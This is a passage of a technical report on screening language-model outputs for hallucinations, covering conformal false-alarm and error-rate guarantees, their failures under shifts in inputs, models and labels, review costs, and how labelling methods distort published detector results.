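A statistical guarantee leaves a margin for this kind of luck. Li and colleagues build theirs from a calibration set of outputs that they know to be correct. They compare the score $t$ of a new output with the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the calibration outputs, where a higher score is more suspicious, and calculate a conformal p-value:

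$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq t\}}{1 + n}$$

An output's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as extreme as its own, divided by one plus the total number of calibration scores. If 19 of 999 correct outputs score at least as high as the new output, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.020. Flagging every output with a p-value of 0.10 or less gives a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

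To see why, suppose that the new output is correct, like those in the calibration set, and comes from the same source. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 outputs, so its chance of landing in the top 100 is 10%. This holds however the scores are distributed, and even if the score is a poor one. It requires only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new output in among the calibration outputs would not change any probabilities.

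The added 1 counts the new output itself, and it prevents a small calibration set from producing p-values lower than the data can support. With nine correct outputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/10, so the screen could never flag anything at a 5% false alarm rate. Flagging at 5% requires at least 19 correct outputs, and flagging at 1% requires at least 99.

The 10% is also an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In 95% of cases, the actual false alarm rate will lie between about 5% and 17% with 99 correct outputs, and between about 8% and 12% with 999. About half of operators who follow the rule will therefore exceed 10%, usually by a little. Li and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, that the rate will stay below the target with a high probability the operator chooses in advance.

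### Combining several scores

No single score works best for every model and every kind of question, so Li and colleagues combine several. Flagging an output whenever any of four p-values is 0.10 or less would flag more than 10% of correct outputs. If the scores were independent, 34% of correct outputs would be flagged.

Their test sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the output if, for any position $j$, the $j$-th smallest is no larger than

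$$\frac{\alpha}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the desired false alarm rate. For four scores the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4$, or 2.083. At a rate of 10%, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048.

Suppose an output has p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.60. The smallest exceeds its limit of 0.012, but the second is below its limit of 0.024, so the test flags the output. If the second p-value had been 0.15, the output would have passed. The sum in the denominator makes the limits stricter to allow for the scores rising and falling together, since they all come from the same sampled answers.

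A simpler rule with the same average false alarm rate would flag any output with a p-value of 0.025 or less, and it would also flag this example. But it can miss outputs that look moderately suspicious on several scores. For example, only the combined test flags an output with four p-values of 0.045. The drawback of the combined test is that when only one score can detect an error, that score's p-value must be 0.012 or less, whereas 0.10 would have been enough if that score were used alone.

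The stronger promise also requires dividing all the limits by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of calibration prompts. For four scores, 1,000 prompts and a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the published condition gives a divisor of about 2.7. This lowers the limits to between 0.004 and 0.018, so the example above is not flagged. Reducing the divisor to 1.2 would require about 17,000 prompts that the model answers correctly.

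In their 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for the strong guarantee. They set the cut-off empirically, at the level that produced a 10% false alarm rate. Their results show how many errors the combined test can find at that rate. An operator who applied the full correction would find fewer.

### Recall at a 10% false alarm rate

The preprint combined four scores and tested them on four open models from 2023 and 2024. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversations about a passage, the combined test caught 57% to 71% of the hallucinations, depending on the model, while semantic entropy alone caught 51% to 57%. On TriviaQA, the combined test caught 82% to 91%.

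The 2026 version by Li and colleagues uses more scores, and recall on the same four models rose to 74–76% on CoQA and 86–90% on TriviaQA. Recall was much lower in other tests. It was 41% on CoQA with Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it was 18% with one model and 44% with another.

In these cases some of the scores were useless, because grouping answers by meaning works poorly for long answers and worked solutions. On GSM8K, standard semantic entropy caught less than 1% of the hallucinations, while flagging outputs at random would have caught 10%. The simplest score, which measures how many words the sampled answers share, caught 33% and 64% on its own, and adding weak scores to it made the screen worse.

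The false alarm guarantee allows all of these results because it concerns only correct outputs. It also does not ensure good precision, which depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. In the CoQA experiments, about two thirds of the prompts counted as hallucinated, partly because a prompt counted as correct only if at least 18 of the model's 20 sampled answers were right. With a recall of 74% and a false alarm rate of 10%, precision is 93% if 65% of outputs are wrong, but 28% if only 5% are wrong.

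### A bound on the errors that pass

People who rely on the unreviewed outputs care more about how many of them are wrong. Jung and colleagues guarantee a limit on that error rate. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate $\alpha$ and a tolerable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The method then looks for a confidence threshold at which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted outputs are wrong. An output counts as wrong if the model's preference differs from that of the human majority.

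The method begins with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it counts the accepted outputs in the calibration set and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. This bound is the highest rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors is still at least $\delta$. The following figures are invented, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both set to 10%.

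| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |

The method stops at 0.90, the last threshold where the upper bound on the rate is below 10%. A threshold tuned to the observed rate would have been 0.85, where that rate is still below 10%.

The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. If the method tried every threshold and kept the loosest one that passed, each unsafe threshold would have its own chance to pass by luck. In a fixed sequence, the guarantee can fail only if the first unsafe threshold passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

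Outputs below the threshold go to a stronger model. In the main experiments, the small Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 judged the cases that fell below Mistral's threshold, and GPT-4 judged those that fell below GPT-3.5's. Cases below GPT-4's threshold got no verdict, and in practice they would go to a person. Each model has its own threshold, set using only the calibration cases that the earlier models passed on to it. With three models, each gets a third of the permitted risk $\delta$, so the guarantee holds for the whole chain.

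Jung and colleagues also needed a better confidence score, because the models' own probabilities overstated how often people would agree with the models' judgments. They showed the model a few preferences from each of five annotators, asked it to judge as each annotator would, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this method reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

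For summaries, where the target was 90% agreement, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of the 1,000 splits, just above the promised 90%. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons. GPT-4 with a merely tuned cut-off gave one on 57.7% but met the target less than half the time. For chatbot conversations, where the target was 85%, the cascade met it in 91.0% of splits and gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases. Only 17.5% of those verdicts came from GPT-4.

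The other 36.8% of those cases still need a decision. A bound on accepted errors, like a false alarm guarantee, can hold for a screen of little use, since a screen that accepts nothing accepts no errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found this problem in a related method. The method splits an answer into claims and deletes those that score below a threshold, so that all the remaining claims are true with a chosen probability. At strict settings it often deleted every claim, and the usual measure of factuality counts an empty answer as correct.

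The bound on accepted errors also depends on how common errors are, whereas the false alarm rate does not. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a screen with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% accepts 875, of which 20, or 2.3%, are wrong. If 200 are wrong, the same screen accepts 800, of which 80, or 10%, are wrong. A promise that at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong would therefore hold only in the first case.

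### New kinds of input

Both guarantees require new outputs to resemble the calibration set. In practice, users start asking about other subjects, or a firm starts processing contracts from another country, and the scores of correct outputs change.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) measured how a change in the source of messages affects a false alarm guarantee for filters that detect unwanted email. A filter calibrated on legitimate messages from the energy company Enron had a guaranteed false alarm rate of 1%, but its rate on legitimate messages from another collection was 2.1%. When Claude supplied the scores, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%, one for each choice of which collection to calibrate on and which to test on. Whether a change of source matters therefore depends on the score, and the operator cannot tell in advance.

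Bounds on accepted errors have failed more badly. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered medical and mathematics questions so that their difficulty changed over the sequence. On the medical questions, two existing methods with a 20% error limit exceeded it in all ten runs. On the mathematics questions, another method with a 5% limit reached 5.4% in one arrangement and 14.6% in another. The questions were the same as before, so a run of hard ones was enough to break the limits. The paper's own method, designed to hold at every point in a stream of questions, stayed within the limit in every run.

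Milder changes can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another group. It still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, though it covered fewer cases. However, the users' questions came from the same website in both groups, and the same models acted as judges.

Li and colleagues calibrated their test on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA and found that its performance hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mixture still contained the kind of question they evaluated it on, and they reported only AUROC and recall at a false alarm rate fixed at 10%. Neither measure would show if a threshold set in advance produced 15% false alarms instead of 10%.

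Recall can also vary from one test to the next even when its average is near the target. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a guarantee on a hallucination detector's recall while varying the mix of inputs. A standard threshold kept recall near the target on average, but recall varied more between tests than with a threshold that adapted to the mix. Detectors that learn from labelled examples can also be sensitive to the mix. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations predicted too many of them where they were rare.

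A guarantee can fail without warning, although the screen's behaviour sometimes reveals the failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a method that produces a list of all plausible answers for each input. On data from a new environment, the list was empty for at least 96% of inputs, although empty lists should be rare. The equivalent for an outlier screen is a sudden rise in the share of flagged outputs. If new material makes the model more confident in its errors, the share may fall instead, and an operator could mistake the fall for an improvement.

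Reviewers' verdicts allow a more direct check of the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the screen flags. Suppose this rate is guaranteed to be at most 2%, and reviewers find that 400 of the flagged outputs in a set of 10,000 outputs are correct. At most 10,000 outputs can be correct, so the false alarm rate is at least 4% and the guarantee has failed. Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs requires extra work, because reviewers must also check outputs that the screen let through. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of these are wrong, a reviewer would have to read 149 of them, chosen at random, without finding an error.

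### A change to the model

The model can change even when the inputs stay the same. A supplier may release a new version, compress the model to save memory, or change the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested compression and temperature on eight small models, using a method that lists the plausible answers to each question with a guarantee that the list will contain the right one 90% of the time. Leaving the right answer off the list corresponds to a false alarm. Three levels of compression and four temperatures gave twelve configurations, and each model's training was the same in all twelve.

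In a test on MMLU-Pro, the models ran with strong compression and a low temperature. The method's list of answers contained the right one 90.2% of the time when calibration used this same configuration. When calibration used one of the other eleven configurations, the figure averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case, so the method rejected the right answer 36% of the time on average instead of the promised 10%.

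Temperature can change whether an answer passes a threshold without changing how the model ranks the answers. A model divides its raw scores for the possible answers by the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. Suppose there are two options, and the right one has a raw score 2 points below the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, the right option gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. At 0.5, it gets $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 1.8%. A threshold of 10% would keep the right option at the higher temperature and reject it at the lower one.

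The damage varied widely. The average fell only to 82.7% on common-sense questions and stayed within a few points of 90% on a set of mobile phone commands. Some mismatches made the method too cautious. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of configurations that predicted the size or direction of the effect. A new model version also changes the weights, so an operator has even less reason to trust the old threshold.

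Calibrating each configuration separately and using the most lenient of the twelve thresholds restored the promised 90% in nearly all cases, but it made the lists longer. An outlier screen with the most lenient threshold would likewise keep its false alarm rate down but miss more errors. Recalibrating after each change avoids this problem, provided the supplier announces its changes.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

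Both guarantees also assume that the calibration outputs are correctly labelled as right or wrong. For thousands of outputs, a program usually does the labelling, and different programs give different labels. Li and colleagues labelled Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the CoQA questions in two ways. The first method counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. It marked 63% of the prompts as hallucinated. The second method used a language model as a judge and marked 84%. The judge must therefore have rejected at least 55% of the prompts that the word-overlap method had accepted.

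The effect of these mistakes depends on their direction. If a calibration set that should contain only correct outputs includes wrong ones, their high scores raise the threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration outputs are wrong and have the 50 highest scores. A threshold that flags the top 100 then flags only 50 of the 950 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 5.3%. That is within the promised 10%, but the screen misses more errors than necessary.

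The opposite mistake, excluding correct outputs, can push the false alarm rate above the promised level. Suppose the program wrongly excludes 100 of 1,000 correct outputs, and these have the highest scores because their wording varies most. A threshold set to flag 10% of the remaining 900 would flag 90 of them and all 100 excluded outputs, for an actual false alarm rate of 19%. This is a worst case, but labels based on wording could plausibly err in this direction, since answers that vary in wording tend to look both uncertain and unlike the reference.

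Labelling mistakes directly affect a bound on accepted errors. If the labels miss a third of the errors, a measured error rate of 10% means a real rate of 15%. A larger calibration set would not help, because it would contain the same share of labelling mistakes.

### What a miss costs

A false alarm rate of 10% is a convention, and it may be far from the cheapest choice. Suppose that a review costs €5 and always corrects an error if there is one, and that an error nobody catches costs $M$ euros. Reviewing an output that has a probability $q$ of being wrong saves $qM$ on average, so it is worthwhile if

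$$q > \frac{5}{M}.$$

If a miss costs €20, only outputs with a hallucination probability above 25% are worth reviewing. The threshold falls to 2.5% if a miss costs €200, and to 0.5% if it costs €1,000.

The operator can estimate these probabilities by grouping past outputs by score and counting the errors in each group. In an invented set of 1,000 outputs, the 50 most suspicious contain 25 errors, the next 100 contain 20, the next 250 contain 15, and the last 600 contain 6. The table gives the total cost of reviews and missed errors.

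| Outputs reviewed | Errors missed | Cost if a miss costs €20 | €200 | €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | €1,320 | €13,200 | €66,000 |
| Top 50 | 41 | €1,070 | €8,450 | €41,250 |
| Top 150 | 21 | €1,170 | €4,950 | €21,750 |
| Top 400 | 6 | €2,120 | €3,200 | €8,000 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

It is cheapest to review 50 outputs if a miss costs €20, 400 if it costs €200, and all of them if it costs €1,000. With 400 reviews, the false alarm rate is 36%, because reviewers read 340 of the 934 correct outputs. At €200 per miss, an operator who wanted a rate of about 10% would review roughly the top 150 and pay €4,950 instead of €3,200. At €1,000 per miss, the screen saves nothing, because missing the 6 errors in the least suspicious group would cost more than reviewing the whole group.

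The cost of a missed error often differs between outputs too. If a model reads invoices and an error could lose the full amount, a €5 review is worth paying for when the probability of an error exceeds 5% on a €100 invoice, or 0.05% on a €10,000 invoice. With a fixed number of reviewers, the operator should rank the invoices by expected loss, which is the probability of an error times the amount. A €10,000 invoice with a 1% chance of error (an expected loss of €100) then comes before a €100 invoice with a 50% chance (€50).

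These calculations come with no guarantee, and the error probabilities go out of date just as a calibrated threshold does. The calculations also assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers correct only half of the errors they see, each review saves half as much, and the limit for a €200 miss rises from 2.5% to 5%.

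## How many errors the screens catch

An operator weighing review effort against the harm from missed errors needs to know how many errors a screen flags and how many of the flagged outputs contain errors. The second figure depends heavily on how rare errors are.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and a screen has a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 350 of the 500 wrong outputs and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. The reviewers get 1,300 outputs, of which only 27% are wrong, and 150 errors pass unread. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate,

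$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies the same screen to three error rates.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,100 | 700 | 75% | 900 |
| 5% | 350 | 950 | 27% | 150 |
| 1% | 70 | 990 | 6.6% | 30 |

When errors are rare, precision depends mostly on false alarms. At an error rate of 1%, raising recall to 100% would raise precision only from 6.6% to 9.2%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 12.4%.

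An error rate of around 5% is realistic for some tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models named software packages that do not exist. The rate ranged from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. An operator could catch these errors without an outlier score by looking up each name in a package index. Tests of hallucination detectors usually contain a much higher proportion of errors, so they report higher precision than an operator would see.

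### What AUROC leaves out

Most studies avoid the problem by reporting AUROC, which compares one correct output with one wrong one, however many of each there are. The screen therefore has the same AUROC in all three rows of the table, although its precision falls from 75% to 6.6%.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag more outputs than any operator could review. Suppose two screens score the same 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong. Screen A ranks 300 of the errors as more suspicious than any correct output and scatters the other 200 evenly among the correct ones. Screen B scatters all 500 errors evenly among the most suspicious 40% of the correct outputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. Reviewers who read the 500 most suspicious outputs will find about 304 errors with screen A and 58 with screen B. If they read the top 4,300, they will find about 382 with screen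 A and all 500 with screen B.

Converting an AUROC into a recall requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.90 corresponds to a recall of 70% at a 10% false alarm rate. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which would correspond to a recall of 44% at the same false alarm rate, and to a precision of 19% if 5% of outputs are wrong. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and Li and colleagues measured recalls from 18% to 91% at this false alarm rate.

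### Labels made by counting shared words

All these figures also depend on labels that mark each test answer as right or wrong. Question sets such as TriviaQA supply short reference answers, and researchers often have a program compare the model's answer with the reference. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that belong to this sequence, and its recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words. The F1 score combines them:

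$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The program counts an answer as correct if its F1 score reaches a cut-off, often 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of word-overlap scoring mislabelling answers. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a twelve-word sentence saying that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference was just "1813", so only one word matched. That gave a precision of 0.08, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.15, and the program labelled the correct answer a hallucination. Another answer gave "23 episodes" where the reference had "24 episodes". Half the words matched, so the wrong answer passed with an F1 score of 0.50.

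The study had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer three sets of questions. It labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the three sets. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across repeated answers.

| | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
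|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Length of the answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Among the established detectors, perplexity had the largest fall, from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%. Since a random score gets 0.50, it may be more informative that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Semantic entropy fell much less, and with Llama both detectors did slightly better under the judge. The word-overlap labels therefore greatly inflated some results but not others.

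Mistral's answering style probably explains much of the difference. On NQ-Open, the word-overlap rule accepted 7.8% of its answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so the rule must have rejected at least 80% of the answers the judge accepted. When the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, the rule accepted 20.9%, presumably because the model imitated the short answers.

The judge's labels are not a perfect standard either. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE-L. But the team had picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the check does not show how accurate the judge is on ordinary answers. The published recall is also 95.7% for both methods, which is impossible if they disagreed on all 200. The study also counted refusals to answer as hallucinations, although a refusal presents nothing false as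 fact. In one test, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions.

### Length as a hidden common cause

The last two rows of the table show why some detectors looked good. With word-overlap labels, the length of Mistral's answer alone had an AUROC of 0.91, higher than any of the detectors. ROUGE-L penalises every extra word, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off, whether or not they were right. A detector that gives long answers suspicious scores will therefore agree with these labels even if it cannot recognise errors. The researchers confirmed the effect by repeating the content of Mistral's answers. Four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although they added no new information.

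Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed how labelling mistakes affect a detector's AUROC in general. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, they pull its AUROC towards 0.50 but do not favour one detector over another. If the mistakes and the score share a cause, such as answer length, the AUROC is biased, and adding more test questions will not remove the bias.

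An invented example shows how a useless score can appear to work. Suppose a model gives 100 long and 100 short answers, and 30 of each are wrong. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.50. Now suppose the labelling program mistakenly marks 35 of the 70 correct long answers as wrong. In total, 65 long and 30 short answers are now marked wrong, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.68. If the 35 mistakes had been spread evenly across long and short answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.50.

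Several confidence scores depend on the length of the answer, including the probability of the whole answer when it is not averaged over the tokens. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with four models, four question sets and seven ways of labelling answers. The labelling method changed both the detectors' scores and their ranking. Four people rated each of 450 answers, and their ratings agreed best with labels from language models acting as judges, which were also the labels least affected by length.

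The two studies got different results on how useful length remains under better labels. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, length competed with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when they came from a judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it still did fairly well with labels from the judge. With sample questions in the prompt, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The studies used different models and compared length with different detectors, which may explain the difference. Length could also be a genuine warning sign, since a longer answer contains more claims that could be false. Because measuring length takes almost no computation, anyone testing a more demanding screen should check that it beats length.

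### What the judge has to decide

Using a judge instead of word overlap still requires a choice between checking that the reference supports the answer and checking that the answer is true. These standards differ when a correct answer adds a true detail. The reference "1813" does not mention Jane Austen, so a judge who strictly requires support would reject the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*.

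Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three small open models answer 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 answers, checking outside sources where the reference was not enough to judge an answer. A second person independently labelled 300 of them. Their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

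The automatic labels agreed with the human ones much less well. The researchers tested word-overlap measures and seven language models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Many of these methods erred mainly by calling true answers hallucinations. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge whether an answer was true, instead of whether the reference supported it, improved agreement with people and reduced this bias. A more capable judge was not necessarily less biased, so an operator cannot rely on a better model to fix the labels.

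Much of the published evidence predates this distinction. Valjakka and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each short answer meant the same as the expected one, but did not separately check whether it was true. Other studies counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score passed a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. The gap between an AUROC of 0.79 in one study and 0.75 in another may therefore come more from how the studies labelled answers than from the detectors.

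People also disagree about which words in an answer are false, which limits the use of their markings as a standard for screens. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, used 154 English texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. They scored each person's markings against the majority of the others, as if that person were a detector. The average F1 score was 0.29 when passages had to match exactly and 0.65 when matches were counted by character. A program that scored 0.65 by character would therefore match the majority about as well as a person does.

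Belikova and Rykov also distinguish between errors that models make naturally, those that researchers provoke and those that researchers construct. A detector's score on one kind, such as the planted values in Xie and colleagues' tests, does not predict its score on another.

### Errors in real conversations

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a test called AuthenHallu from conversations people had with 25 chatbots between April and August 2023. They chose 400 English dialogues, each with two questions and two responses, and left out topics such as story writing and programming, where correctness is hard to judge. People labelled the 800 responses and found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%). The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates and times.

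Ren and colleagues showed six openly available models each question and response, and asked whether the response contained a hallucination. This was a test of language models as judges and not of outlier scores, because the models read the text and gave a verdict without measuring how unusual it was.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 46% | 51% |
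| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63% | 65% | 64% |

F1 here combines the precision and recall of the judge's flags, using the same formula as for word overlap. The best judge, Qwen-3-32B, scored 63.91%. It reached 64.27% when it could also see the earlier conversation, though that context made most other models worse. Letting several models vote did not beat the best single judge, probably because they made many of the same mistakes.

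An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A rule that flags every response would have a precision of 31.4%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 48%. Three of the six judges scored only three or four points higher, and Mistral-7B scored lower. For a firm with few reviewers, Mistral-7B would still be far more useful than flagging everything. F1 does not reflect this because it gives equal weight to precision and recall and ignores the correct outputs that a screen lets through.

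Qwen-3-32B's figures correspond to 256 flagged responses, of which 162 contained hallucinations, and to a false alarm rate of 17%. With the same recall and false alarm rate on 10,000 outputs, 5% of them with errors, it would flag about 1,950, and 17% of those flagged would contain errors.

The judges' scores look less poor when compared with people's. Three annotators independently labelled half of the dialogues, and the average F1 score between pairs of annotators was 74%. Some of the gap between Qwen-3-32B and a perfect score therefore comes from cases on which trained people also disagree. The set dates from 2023 and includes no leading commercial model as a judge, so the results probably underestimate what a model judge could do now.

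### Comparing the scores with one another

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), from the US healthcare company CVS Health, compared outlier scores and model judges on the same test. It used two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two of multiple-choice questions (CSQA and AI2-ARC), two of open questions (NQ-Open and PopQA), and two of arithmetic problems (GSM8K and SVAMP).

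They compared three kinds of score. Black-box scores measure how closely an answer agrees with 15 other answers to the same question. White-box scores are either the geometric mean or the minimum of the answer's token probabilities. Judge scores come from a model that rates the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. An ensemble takes a weighted average of several scores, with weights tuned on already graded answers. For Gemini, the table gives the F1 of the best score of each kind.

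| | CSQA | AI2-ARC | NQ-Open | PopQA | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| White-box | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Judge | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Tuned ensemble | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Bouchard and Chauhan coded correct answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0, so their F1 scores appear to measure how well each method finds correct answers, not errors. A high score may mean only that the model was usually right. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have given an F1 score of 0.82. The best black-box score was 0.89, a modest gain, and the best judge scored below 0.82.

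The published precision and recall allow a rough calculation of how many errors the black-box scores caught. On SVAMP, the screen identified correct answers with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.91. Of 700 correct answers, it therefore accepted about 637, along with 104 wrong ones. It flagged the other 196 wrong answers, about 65% of all errors, but also 9% of the correct answers. On NQ-Open, where Gemini was right only 28% of the time, the same calculation shows that the screen flagged 76% of errors and 36% of correct answers. If these rates held on outputs with 5% errors, about 28% of the outputs flagged at the SVAMP rates would be errors, and about 10% at the NQ-Open rates.

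The ensemble was less of an advance than the paper claims. It beat the best single score only on GSM8K, tied it on two datasets, and fell behind on three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, though, because the best single score can be identified only after seeing the results. On NQ-Open, for instance, agreement in meaning worked best. The lowest token probability was the best white-box score there but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K. An operator who does not know in advance which score will work best may reasonably prefer an ensemble that is usually close to the best.

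On SVAMP, the better of the two judges had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing, against 0.88 for semantic entropy. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer models might judge better. They also did not test summarizing documents or extracting information from them, which many firms use models for.

### Current models and everyday use

None of these studies tested an outlier score on a 2026 flagship model, and recall figures for such models are hard to find. The nearest evidence is Sánchez's small test of stated confidence, in which the same threshold caught four times as large a share of Claude Fable 5's errors as of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Given that difference, it would be unwise to assume that recall measured on GPT-3.5 or Mistral-7B applies to current models. Better models also make fewer errors, which lowers precision even if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same.

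None of these studies measured a screen in everyday use, either. Bouchard and Chauhan work for a company that might well run one, but they state that their examples are hypothetical and do not reflect its practices. Such a company could calculate its screen's precision from the reviewers' verdicts on flagged outputs, but not its recall.

A more useful test would start with the number of reviews an operator can afford. Suppose a current model has produced 10,000 outputs in normal use, and the operator can afford to review 500. The screen picks the 500 most suspicious outputs, and people check them against the facts. If 180 are wrong, the screen's precision is 36%. To estimate recall, people also check 1,000 outputs chosen at random from the remaining 9,500. If 30 of these are wrong, the screen missed about 285 errors, and its recall is 180 out of 465, or about 39%. Even after 1,500 checks,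 the recall estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 49%.

Reviewing 500 outputs at random would have found about 23 errors, so this invented screen would find nearly eight times as many as chance. The 500 longest outputs would make a harder baseline, as would the 500 that a model judge rates most doubtful. Comparing two screens takes much less work than measuring the recall of one. Both select 500 outputs from the same 10,000, and any output that both select counts equally for each, so reviewers can find out which screen catches more errors by checking only the outputs that just one screen selected.

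## Whether outlier checks reveal systematic bias

A check that compares outputs only with one another may miss a systematic bias completely, because the bias shifts the whole group. Suppose a language model gives five essays the grades 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2.35, and the 8 has a z-score of 1.71. If the model had been one point harsher throughout, the grades would be 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The mean drops to 3, but the standard deviation is still 2.35 and the top grade still scores 1.71. For any constant $c$ taken off every value,

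$$\frac{(x_i-c)-(\bar{x}-c)}{s} = \frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}.$$

The modified z-score doesn't reveal the bias, because the median moves with the grades (the top grade scores 3.37 in both cases). Comparing papers with their neighbours, as Xie and colleagues do, doesn't reveal it either if the model misreads all of them in the same way. A confidence score may also miss the bias, since a harsh grader can produce confidence scores as high as a fair one's.

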